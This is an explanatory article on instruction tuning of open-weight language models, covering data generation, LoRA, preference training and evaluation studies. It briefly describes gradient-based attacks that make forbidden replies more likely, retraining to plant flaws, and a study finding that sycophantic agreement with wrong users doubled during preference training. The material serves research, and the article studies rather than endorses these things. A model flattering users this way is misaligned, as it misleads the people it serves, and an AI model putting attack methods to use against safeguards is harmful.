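# Instruction tuning of open-weight base models and their use in safety and security research

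## Base models, open weights and instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is further training that turns a base language model, which only continues text, into one that carries out requests. The developer shows the model many instructions, each paired with a good answer, until it produces similar answers itself. Strong base models became available for download in early 2023, and since then university groups, companies and hobbyists have built assistants this way at low cost. Safety and security researchers attack these assistants, test defences on them and sometimes train them to misbehave. They can do much more of this work when they have the model itself rather than just an account with the company that runs it.

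### What a base model does

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is the best-known early example. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes some of GPT-3's faults to its being trained to predict the next word of internet text rather than to do what a user wants.

In an example from the post, OpenAI gave GPT-3 the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." The model wrote four more requests in the same style, on gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, the instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, began its reply with "People went to the moon".

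GPT-3's output is a reasonable prediction. On a web page, a bare request like that is probably part of a list of exercises or essay titles, so the next item would follow it. Base models can do a great deal when the prompt looks like the start of the right document. For example, the largest of Meta's first LLaMA models, before any instruction tuning, got a one-line introduction to a recommendation letter for a job as a dragon feeder at the "Magic Unicorn Corporation". It wrote the letter, including blanks for the candidate's name.

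Users of GPT-3 also got work out of it by wording their prompts carefully. OpenAI's labellers, the people it paid to write and judge outputs, preferred InstructGPT even when GPT-3's prompt carried a prefix meant to put it in an "instruction-following mode". They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind the post, opens by stating that a bigger model is not inherently better at following a user's intent.

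### The stages of training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The list for Meta's Llama 3.1 has 128,000 entries. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes how likely each entry on the list is to come next. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine this computation. The smallest LLaMA model has about 6.7 billion weights, which make a file of about 13 gigabytes when stored at two bytes each.

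Pretraining sets the weights. They start out random, and the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, measuring at each token how badly it predicted what came next. The measure is the loss:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ is the set of all the model's weights, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token given the tokens before it. A token assigned a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one assigned 0.01 adds 4.6. Pretraining adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the total loss, and the resulting model is called the base model. Meta pretrained its Llama 2 models, released in July 2023, on 2 trillion tokens.

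Fine-tuning is any further training that starts from a pretrained model's weights instead of random ones. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on instructions paired with good answers, and its training computation is almost the same as in pretraining. The developer joins each instruction and its answer into one text and trains the model to predict it, often counting only the answer's tokens in the loss so that the model learns to write answers instead of more questions. Meta did this for Llama 2-Chat with 27,540 pairs, a tiny amount of data compared with the 2 trillion tokens used in pretraining.

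Many assistants are trained no further, but the large developers usually go on to train on people's preferences. In OpenAI's version, labellers ranked several outputs for the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learned to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning then pushed GPT-3 towards outputs that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI reported that the whole procedure used under 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and suggested that it mainly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. That is plausible, but the small share of compute and data is only indirect evidence for it. A small amount of training can still change a good deal, and only controlled experiments can measure how much. The procedure also lowered scores on some academic language tasks, and OpenAI mixed a little of the original pretraining text back in to limit the damage.

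The training described so far does not teach a model to refuse requests. OpenAI warned in the same post that training a model to follow instructions may make it easier to misuse, because it will also follow harmful ones, and called reliable refusal an open research problem. Safety tuning teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It uses the same methods, with data that pairs harmful requests with refusals or ranks refusals first, and developers tend to blend it into the stages after pretraining. For Llama 2-Chat, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Developers can also leave safety tuning out. A study that gets harmful answers from a model without it has not defeated any safeguard, so the study's success rates mean little unless the reader knows how the model was trained.

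### Open weights and full openness

An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of how widely people use open models, applies the term to any weights on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing models, regardless of licence or how much the developer has disclosed about training.

In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for models whose weights are released with the training data and code, so that others can replicate the model as well as run it. The Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), EleutherAI's Pythia and Hugging Face's SmolLM meet that standard, but Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek do not. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because Nvidia publishes much but not all of the data.

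Full openness is rare among the best-known releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports an analysis of sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. But the report also cites a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

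A researcher who has only the weights can examine the model's internals, but cannot look up whether a test question was already in the pretraining text or which refusals the developer trained in. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call information about data, code and methods "outside-the-box" access, and list it separately from access to the model's internals because having one does not provide the other.

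### What white-box access allows

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it, meaning that they have the weights, can observe every intermediate computation and can change the model. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, which is roughly what customers of a paid interface (an API) get. Some APIs also return token probabilities, which Casper and colleagues class as grey-box access. They drew up these categories to argue that auditors of closed commercial models should get more than black-box access.

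What attackers gain most from is the gradient. Take any score computed from the model's output, such as the loss above. Its gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number the score depends on, and each slope gives how fast the score would rise or fall if that number alone moved slightly. Training runs on gradients. At each step the developer computes the slope of the loss for every weight and moves each weight a small distance downhill:

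θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where ∇L is the gradient and η a small step size. An attacker can hold the weights still and compute slopes for the prompt instead, which gives an estimate of which changes to the prompt would make a forbidden reply more probable. Without gradients the attacker must try changes and watch the replies. With a list of 128,000 tokens, a prompt of only twenty tokens has about 10¹⁰² possible forms. Attacks through queries alone do exist, including attacks prepared on one model and then used on another, but Casper and colleagues judge black-box testing unreliable at finding the failures that ordinary test sets miss.

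Researchers with the weights can also inspect a model's internal states. As the model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these activations, compare them between harmless and harmful requests, or alter them midway to see how the output changes.

Open weights also let researchers retrain a model. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model has but does not normally display, and it shows what others could do to the model after release. Some companies have sold fine-tuning as a service, but the provider chooses the method, can screen the data and keeps the resulting weights.

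Downloaded weights also stay fixed, whereas the model behind a paid service can change. In January 2022 OpenAI announced that InstructGPT models were now the default on its API, so customers who relied on the default got a different model. According to a footnote in the announcement, the deployed models were updated versions trained by a slightly different method that OpenAI had not yet described, so anyone testing the service was not testing the exact model in the InstructGPT paper. With open weights, another group can run the same prompts on the same model years later.

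Commercial systems often have filters around the model, and from outside it is hard to tell whether the model or a filter stopped a reply. Casper and colleagues count this among the limits of black-box tests. A researcher with the weights can run the model without filters. This makes experiments cleaner, but the results describe only the model, and a company's finished product may be harder to break or may have different weaknesses.

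### LLaMA and the families in use now

Until 2023, university researchers had few good models to use these methods on. Meta's OPT and the community-built BLOOM came out in 2022, but neither came close to the commercial assistants in ability. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues wrote in *Alpaca* that academic work on instruction-following models was difficult because no easily accessible model approached the abilities of closed ones such as OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

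Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, as base models only, in four sizes from about 7 to 65 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3, which is more than ten times larger, on most of the benchmarks Meta reported. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied, case by case and for non-commercial use. On 3 March someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network, and people could then get them without applying.

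Taori and colleagues at Stanford named two obstacles to building an instruction-following model on an academic budget: finding a strong base model and finding good instruction data. LLaMA gave them the base model, and they used a commercial model to generate the data. They released their assistant, Alpaca, built on the smallest LLaMA, within weeks of LLaMA's release. Llama 2 followed in July 2023 in both base and chat versions, so researchers could compare a safety-tuned model with the base model it came from.

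Llama has since lost its lead as the model people build on. Lambert and Brand counted new derivatives (fine-tuned or otherwise adapted versions of a published model) on Hugging Face. Llama's monthly share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026, when Alibaba's Qwen had 69% and Google's Gemma about 10%. Later figures are consistent with this shift. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey, gives more than 170,000 models derived from Qwen.

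The picture is less settled for research papers than for derivatives posted on a website. *Llama remains research's dominant open model*, an automated count of AI preprints by the software vendor Keenable, found Llama in 1.92% of titles or abstracts in the third quarter of 2026, up to 24 August, and Qwen in 1.30%. This is weak evidence of use, because a paper can mention a model without running it. Researchers may well keep using older models, though, to compare their results with earlier ones. Lambert lists Llama 3 and three generations of Qwen, up to Qwen3.5, among the open-weight models used for research. Olmo 3 is the newest on his list of fully open models.

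| Family | Developer | What is public | Example release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba | Weights | Qwen3.5, February 2026 |
| Llama | Meta | Weights | Llama 3.1, July 2024 |
| Gemma | Google | Weights | Gemma 3, March 2025 |
| Mistral | Mistral AI | Weights | Mistral 7B, September 2023 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Weights | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Weights | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 |
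| GLM | Zhipu | Weights | GLM-5.3, August 2026 |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | Weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 |
| Olmo | Ai2 | Weights, data and code | Olmo 3, November 2025 |
| Pythia | EleutherAI | Weights, data and code | Pythia, April 2023 |

The strongest open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a common index on 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind by the same measure. But few university groups can retrain a model as large as Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, over 160 times as many as the smallest LLaMA. Models under 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand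 tracked. Experiments on small models take little compute to run and repeat, but separate evidence is needed to show that their results hold for the largest models.

### Kinds of evidence

Research on these models draws on several kinds of evidence. In a controlled comparison, researchers train two or more models from the same base and vary only the data or the method, so they can trace a difference in behaviour to its cause. Attack experiments measure how often an input gets a model to do something it should decline, and defence experiments measure whether a change lowers that rate. In retraining experiments, researchers alter the weights, either to find out whether safeguards survive or to plant a flaw and study it. Records of use, such as download counts and listings of derivatives, partly show what people outside the laboratory do with modified models. Cost accounts state what the builders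 spent and which expenses they excluded. Licences and terms of service govern what a builder may do with a base model and with text from another company's model.

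## How instruction data is generated and used to train a model

Writing instruction data by hand is slow, because someone has to think of varied tasks and someone with the right knowledge has to answer them. In late 2022, a group led from the University of Washington used GPT-3 to write nearly all of its instruction data. Alpaca's developers adapted the method a few months later. Developers have since changed where the instructions come from and added further training stages, but they still rely heavily on model-written answers.

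### Self-Instruct, step by step

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started with a pool of 175 seed tasks that they and their labmates wrote, each with an instruction and one worked example. Of these, 25 were classification tasks, whose answers come from a short list of labels. As GPT-3 generated new instructions, they added the ones that passed a filter to the pool.

To generate new instructions, the program drew eight from the pool, six written by people and two by GPT-3. The researchers included the two generated ones to make the new instructions more varied. The program put all eight in a numbered list under the line "Come up with a series of tasks", and GPT-3 continued the list from an empty ninth item. GPT-3's tendency to follow a request with more requests, as in the moon landing example, made it a poor assistant but was useful for extending the list.

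GPT-3 then labeled each new instruction as a classification task or not, guided by 31 labeled examples in the prompt. The label determined how the program generated the rest of the example. For non-classification tasks, it used the input-first method, in which GPT-3 wrote an input, if the instruction needed one, and then the output. An instruction to sort a list needs a list as input, for example, while a question about exercises needs no input.

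The input-first method, in which GPT-3 wrote an input before its label, produced lopsided data for classification tasks. For example, when the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote correct sentences, so most examples had the same label. Wang and colleagues therefore used an output-first method for these tasks, in which GPT-3 listed the possible labels and then wrote an input to fit each one.

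The filter's main job was to keep out near-copies. It used ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap between two texts. Take the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and call its length ℓ. If the texts have m and n words, then

ROUGE-L = 2ℓ / (m + n)

which runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical texts. "Write a short poem about the sea" and "Write a short story about the sea" have seven words each and share six in order, so they score 12/14, or 0.86. The program rejected a new instruction if it scored 0.7 or more against any instruction already in the pool, so the second of these would have gone. "Compose a few verses on the ocean" scores only 0.29 against the first and would have stayed, although it asks for the same thing. The filter removes repeated wording and lets repeated meaning through.

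Simpler rules removed instructions that mentioned images or graphs, which GPT-3 could not process, and examples that gave different outputs for the same input. This left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. The outputs were short, averaging 19 words.

Wang and colleagues then checked a random sample of 200 instructions, with one example for each:

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
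| Is the input appropriate? | 79% |
| Is the output a correct and acceptable response? | 58% |
| Are all the fields valid? | 54% |

GPT-3 was much better at inventing tasks than at doing them. The audit is small, and one of the paper's authors was the only judge. From sampling error alone, the share of fully valid examples could be anywhere from about 47% to 61%. Even at 61%, more than a third of the examples would have some fault. Wang and colleagues argue that most of the faulty examples are partly right or at least in the right format, so a model can still learn from them how to respond to an instruction. That is reasonable for format but not for facts. When they had a later InstructGPT model rewrite all the outputs, the model they trained on the new version did better, so the wrong answers had hurt performance.

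In Self-Instruct, GPT-3 generated the instruction data and was then fine-tuned on it. Its weights were not public, so the researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and could not find out which weights it updated or how.

### What Alpaca and Vicuna changed

Taori and colleagues kept the 175 seed tasks but used a different teacher, text-davinci-003, the InstructGPT model that had improved Self-Instruct's outputs. It wrote both the instructions and the answers. They also simplified the pipeline, mostly to save money, and ended up with 52,000 different instructions, each with an answer. Training the smallest LLaMA model on this data took three hours on eight data-centre GPUs.

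Self-Instruct fine-tuned GPT-3 on data that GPT-3 had generated, whereas Alpaca used distillation in the usual sense, training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, text-davinci-003. Alpaca picked up the stronger model's style along with its answers. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca typically wrote shorter replies than ChatGPT, and attributed this to the short outputs of text-davinci-003.

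LMSYS, a group from several universities, released Vicuna later the same month. In *Vicuna* (2023), LMSYS reports collecting about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT, instead of generating data. The instructions therefore came from real users and included follow-up questions and changes of mind, which a list of separate tasks lacks, but the answers still came from a commercial model. LMSYS removed some inappropriate or poor conversations but did not plan to release the dataset, so outsiders cannot audit it as Wang and colleagues audited theirs.

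LMSYS had to change the training code to handle conversations. Alpaca had been trained on texts of up to 512 tokens, so LMSYS raised the limit to 2,048 and split longer conversations to fit. The code also had to find every reply in a conversation and train on all of them, using the user's messages only as context. LMSYS said its dataset was 40 times the size of Alpaca's. It had only about a third more items, so nearly all of the difference must come from their length.

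### The training loss

All of these projects trained their models in much the same way. Let x be the instruction, with its input if it has one, and let y₁, y₂ and so on be the tokens of the answer. The loss for one example is

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

This is the pretraining loss with the sum limited to the answer's tokens. The instruction still affects every probability in the formula.

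Suppose an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, their losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the total is about 2.30. This total equals −log 0.1, where 0.1 is the product of the three probabilities and the model's chance of writing exactly this answer. The second token accounts for more than half of the loss, so raising its probability can reduce the total most. If training raised all three probabilities to 0.9, the total would fall to 0.32.

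The last token of an answer is usually a special end marker. Training on it teaches the model to stop, which a base model often fails to do. For example, Wang and colleagues found that untuned GPT-3 kept producing irrelevant and repetitive text.

The loss does not depend on whether the teacher's answer is true. If the teacher wrongly wrote that Dar es Salaam is the capital of Tanzania, the loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write the same. Each token's probability is also calculated from the teacher's earlier tokens, even where the student would have written something else, so the student gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

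### Training with less memory

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. For every weight it trains, the software has to store a gradient and usually running averages that help set the size of each step. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that fine-tuning all of GPT-3 took 1.2 terabytes of GPU memory, although the weights fill only 350 gigabytes. The paper's method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), reduced the requirement to about the size of the weights.

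LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, which are grids of numbers that multiply the activations passing through a layer. For a frozen matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapted layer uses

W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is a small number, the rank. Only A and B change during training.

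In the smallest LLaMA, the attention layers, which let the model relate each token to earlier ones, use matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million values each. At rank 8, B and A have 32,768 values each, so the adapter trains 65,536 values, about 0.4% of the number in W. The product BA is still 4,096 by 4,096 and can change every value in W, but not independently, because it can affect the layer's output in only eight directions. Hu and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning rarely needs more freedom than this, and on GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two was enough for the tasks they tried.

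B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the base model when training begins. After training, the builder can either add BA to W, so that the model runs as fast as the base model, or keep the adapter as a separate file. One of Hu and colleagues' adapters for GPT-3 was 35 megabytes. At that size, a laboratory can store a hundred variants of one model in little more space than the model itself, which is useful for experiments that compare many training sets.

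The original experiments put adapters only on attention matrices. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) trained the smallest LLaMA on Alpaca's data and found that the usual placement, on two attention matrices in each layer, did not match full fine-tuning. Putting adapters on every linear layer did match it, and the adapters' rank made no difference. Their method, also called QLoRA, stores each frozen weight in 4 bits instead of 16 and keeps the adapters at 16 bits. This cut the memory needed to fine-tune the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA from over 780 gigabytes to under 48, which fits on a single professional GPU.

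### Instructions from documents and real users

When a teacher model writes every answer, its errors enter the training data. One way to avoid this is to take answers that people have already written and generate only the instructions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, trained LLaMA on 3,200 human-written pairs in reverse, so that it read an answer and predicted the instruction. They ran this model on 502,000 passages from the web, scored the resulting pairs with a second model trained on the same human-written pairs in the usual direction, and kept about 42,000. Without this selection, training on the generated pairs did not improve the model, however many they used.

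Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch applied a similar idea to far more text in *FineInstructions* (January 2026). They gathered about 18 million queries that people typed into chatbots, search engines and forums, and turned each into a template by replacing its specifics with a description of what belongs there. For example, a request to compare two named products becomes a request to compare any two products. For each web document, a search system finds templates that the document could answer. A small language model then fills in the templates and marks the passages that make up each answer. At least 80% of the answer must be copied from the document. Another model grades each instruction-answer pair from 1 to 5, and only pairs that score 4 or higher are kept.

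The result is over a billion pairs, enough to pretrain on. Patel and colleagues trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from random weights on these pairs alone, and other models rated the resulting replies better than those of models trained on the original documents. The researchers concede that ordinary pretraining probably still produces a model that predicts text better. The instructions are also limited in variety, since about half come from templates based on one collection of search questions.

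A model trained like this has no base version in the usual sense. The line between base and instruction-tuned models is also becoming less clear in more ordinary models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) deliberately added instruction data and written-out reasoning to a late stage of their base model's training, to prepare it for the training that followed. They also note that Alibaba did not release a base version of Qwen 3 32B. When an experiment starts from a recent base model, its "before" condition may already include some instruction tuning, and the experimenter can check only if the developer publishes its data.

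Other projects keep real users' questions and generate new answers. In *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 250,333 English requests from a public log of a million chatbot conversations and used open-weight Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models as teachers to generate the answers. Open-weight teachers have become common since 2023. At least four of the six earlier datasets in the paper's comparison use answers from Llama or Gemma models.

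Having the teacher's weights also let them change how it writes. They suspected that a teacher's factual knowledge is mostly noise in the training data, because a student cannot absorb it from a few examples. They therefore ran the teacher alongside its own base model and chose each token by

score = log p(tuned teacher) − log p(base model)

If the tuned teacher gives one word a probability of 0.4 and the base model gives it 0.1, the word scores ln(0.4/0.1), or about 1.39. A word with a probability of 0.5 in both models scores zero, so the method prefers the first word even though the second is more probable under the teacher. To keep the text sensible, the method considers only words with a reasonably high probability under the teacher. Students trained on these answers generally scored higher than students trained on the teacher's normal answers, with gains on at least some of the tests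 for every teacher-student pair. The method requires a teacher with a published base version, so it cannot use a model available only through an API.

Self-Instruct's filter checked for repetition and did little about wrong answers. *DS2-Instruct* (Xu, Samia and Liu, 2026) filters for correctness by having the teacher answer each generated question several times. It drops the question if too few of the final answers agree, and otherwise keeps the most common answer. This method suits mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where a program can compare final answers, but it has no obvious equivalent for a letter or a poem. It also lets through any mistake the teacher makes consistently.

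Soro, a model for Tajik published in April 2026, combines several of these methods. Tajik has little text online and very few ready-made questions and answers. Liashkov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2026), in *Soro*, started from Google's Gemma 3 because it did best on their Tajik tests and its tokenizer suits the language, using 2.4 tokens for an average Tajik word, compared with 2.8 for Llama 3.1. They first continued pretraining on 1.9 billion tokens of Tajik, using LoRA at rank 64 or 128, so that the model would learn more of the language. They then tuned it on instructions at rank 32, reasoning that changing a model's manner requires a lower rank than teaching it new knowledge.

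Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generated 40,000 instruction examples in the style of a teacher, using passages from Tajik school textbooks and other references. Native speakers checked several hundred of them for facts, grammar, tone and traces of other languages, and corrected or removed the bad ones. Liashkov and colleagues report a "low defect rate" but give no figure, so the data's quality is hard to compare with that of Self-Instruct's. Instruction tuning took 14 to 16 hours on one GPU. They then averaged the model's weights with those of the original Gemma 3 to recover general abilities that the Tajik training might have weakened.

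| Dataset | Who wrote the instructions | Who wrote the answers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, 2022 | GPT-3, from 175 human seeds | GPT-3 | 82,439 examples |
| Alpaca, 2023 | text-davinci-003, from the same seeds | text-davinci-003 | 52,000 examples |
| Vicuna, 2023 | ChatGPT users | ChatGPT | 70,000 conversations |
| Backtranslation, 2023 | LLaMA | Authors of web pages | 42,000 examples |
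| FineInstructions, 2026 | Real users, adapted by a small model | Authors of web pages, lightly edited by a small model | Over 1 billion examples |
| Contrastive decoding, 2026 | Chatbot users | Qwen3 or Gemma 3 | 250,333 examples |
| Soro, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, from textbooks | Gemini 2.5 Flash, from textbooks | 40,000 examples |

### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Alpaca and Vicuna stopped after instruction tuning, and for some time researchers outside the large developers had no complete public recipe for the later stages that gave competitive results. Ai2 published one, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), in November 2024. It starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and includes the data, code and weights for each stage.

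Tülu 3 was instruction-tuned on 939,344 prompts, many from existing public datasets and many new. GPT-4o wrote new problems, each from the point of view of a different persona, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks, drawn from a set of about 250,000. The personas make the prompts varied from the start, whereas Self-Instruct had to remove repeats afterwards. About 12% of the prompts concern safety, including harmful requests and attempted jailbreaks, so Tülu 3 gets much of its safety tuning while it learns to follow instructions.

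The second stage trains on preferences by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Each training item has a prompt x, a better answer c and a worse answer w. Let p be the model in training and p₀ a frozen copy of it from before the stage began. The loss is

L = −log σ( β [ log (p(c|x) / p₀(c|x)) − log (p(w|x) / p₀(w|x)) ] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a constant that the developer sets. The bracket measures how far training has moved the model towards the better answer and away from the worse one. At the start p and p₀ are the same, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 5 and the bracket reaches 0.2, the loss falls to 0.31. Lambert and colleagues used a version that divides each log probability by the length of the answer, so that long answers do not count for more. Some of their answers came from the model they were training, and others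 came from other models.

The third stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or an instruction to write exactly three paragraphs. It gets a fixed reward for passing and nothing for failing. No other model judges the answers, so the model being trained can't earn reward by appealing to a judge's preferences. The method works only for tasks with checkable results.

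The scores after each stage for the Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters show what each one contributed:

| Test | After instruction tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Safety, average of six tests | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Average of all tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |

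Most of the gain came from preference training. The safety score was highest right after instruction tuning and then fell. It also fell in the 70-billion-parameter version, from 94.4 to 88.3, but dropped only a point in the largest version. A study that attacks "Tülu 3" therefore needs to specify which training stage's weights it uses.

Olmo 3, from November 2025, applies the same sequence to a base model whose training data is public. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the recipe in its experiments, Olmo 3 was trained on 2.1 million instruction examples, more than twice as many as Tülu 3, and then on 150,000 preference pairs. The model is fully open, but Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter post from the project, describes the instruct and reasoning versions as distilled from a range of other companies' leading models, both open and closed.

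Most of the preference pairs were made without judging the individual answers. Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller, wrote the rejected one. The larger model is usually right more often, so this is an easy way to get a contrast, but the two models can differ in other ways that the student will also learn. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports one such effect, sycophantic agreement, which means agreeing with a user who is wrong. Its rate in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more than doubled during preference training and stayed high after reinforcement learning. Training only on the Qwen pairs produced more of it than training only on pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged.

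The stages after base-model training now take up a good part of the work. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before answering, took about 56 days. Nine of those days went to the later stages, including repeated runs to find good settings. Ai2 then continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1 Think, VentureBeat reported. In October 2026, Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, software for training larger models that use only some of their weights on each token.

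Ettinger and colleagues also made a version of Olmo 3 called RL-Zero, which skips instruction tuning and preference training and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. They wanted to test the effect of reinforcement learning alone. When a model's pretraining data is secret, it may already contain the test questions. Other researchers had found that, in such cases, rewarding a model at random could improve its scores about as much as rewarding correct answers. With Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues could remove any overlap between the base model's data and the reinforcement learning problems.

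Outside researchers have since rerun these stages. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of whether one can detect what a model was trained on, repeated all three on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The preference training ran on eight GPUs. In the reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight answers to each problem, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the eight. If two of the eight are right and a right answer earns 1, the average is 0.25, so the right answers count as 0.75 above it and the wrong ones as 0.25 below. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The team recorded which problems had produced differing scores, and so knew which ones had influenced the model. *Alignment Pretraining* used Olmo's instruction tuning and preference training but left out the reinforcement learning, so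 its results apply to models at an earlier stage than the finished Olmo 3.

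## What training on generated data adds, in controlled comparisons

The groups that first trained assistants on generated data reported results close to those of commercial models. Wang and colleagues tested their Self-Instruct model on 119 language tasks absent from its training data, with 100 examples of each. They scored its answers from 0 to 100 by ROUGE-L overlap with reference answers. GPT-3 scored 6.8 before the training and 39.9 after. An early InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had trained with human-written answers, scored 40.8.

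Much of that rise probably came from a change in the form of the answers. Untuned GPT-3 rambles, which lowers the overlap even when the model knows the answer. T5-LM, another untuned model, has a sixteenth of GPT-3's parameters but scored 25.7 on the same test. T5-LM probably did not know more than GPT-3, so 6.8 must understate what GPT-3 could do.

Taori and colleagues compared Alpaca with its teacher, text-davinci-003. Five of the project's student authors judged pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. With so few comparisons, the true win rate could be from about 43% to 58% because of sampling error alone. The prompts were mostly everyday requests, such as writing emails and social media posts. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and variety, and noticed that Alpaca often made up facts, even compared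 with its teacher.

LMSYS evaluated Vicuna by having GPT-4 write 80 questions and score each answer out of 10. Vicuna scored 638 in total and ChatGPT scored 693, which is the source of the often-repeated figure that Vicuna reached 92% of ChatGPT's score. But when GPT-4 compared Vicuna with untuned LLaMA, LLaMA got 74% of Vicuna's total, so even a poor assistant scores fairly high on this scale. Vicuna's total also changed with its opponent, from 638 against ChatGPT to 694 against LLaMA. LMSYS called the evaluation "non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was a poor judge of mathematics and code.

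### The 2023 imitation study

The judges of Alpaca and Vicuna assessed each answer as a whole, and neither test scored factual accuracy separately. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, collected overall judgments and also measured factual accuracy. They trained student models from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion). Their main dataset combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on public chat servers. They varied the amount of data, from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, independently of base model size.

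About 70 crowd workers compared the student models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the student models' answers as good as or better than ChatGPT's. Adding imitation data soon stopped improving the ratings, but using larger base models continued to improve them.

The researchers also tested the students on three standard benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), Natural Questions (questions about facts found in Wikipedia), and HumanEval (short programming problems). Training on the broad imitation data never raised the students' scores above those of their base models, and sometimes lowered them. Scores improved with a larger base model but not with more imitation data.

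The raters missed this because the students had learned ChatGPT's style. Gudibande and colleagues compared each model's answers with a ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. As a rough upper limit, they made the same comparison with a second answer from ChatGPT:

| Measure | Untuned LLaMA | Student, 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
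| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's answer length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

By these measures the student was almost as similar to ChatGPT as ChatGPT was to itself. In one example, both models explained how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, using an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but the differences the student listed were wrong. A crowd worker who does not know the subject would have to look it up to notice. The researchers left coding prompts out of the human test because crowd workers could not judge them reliably. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', which is a reason to distrust Vicuna's 92% as a measure of ability.

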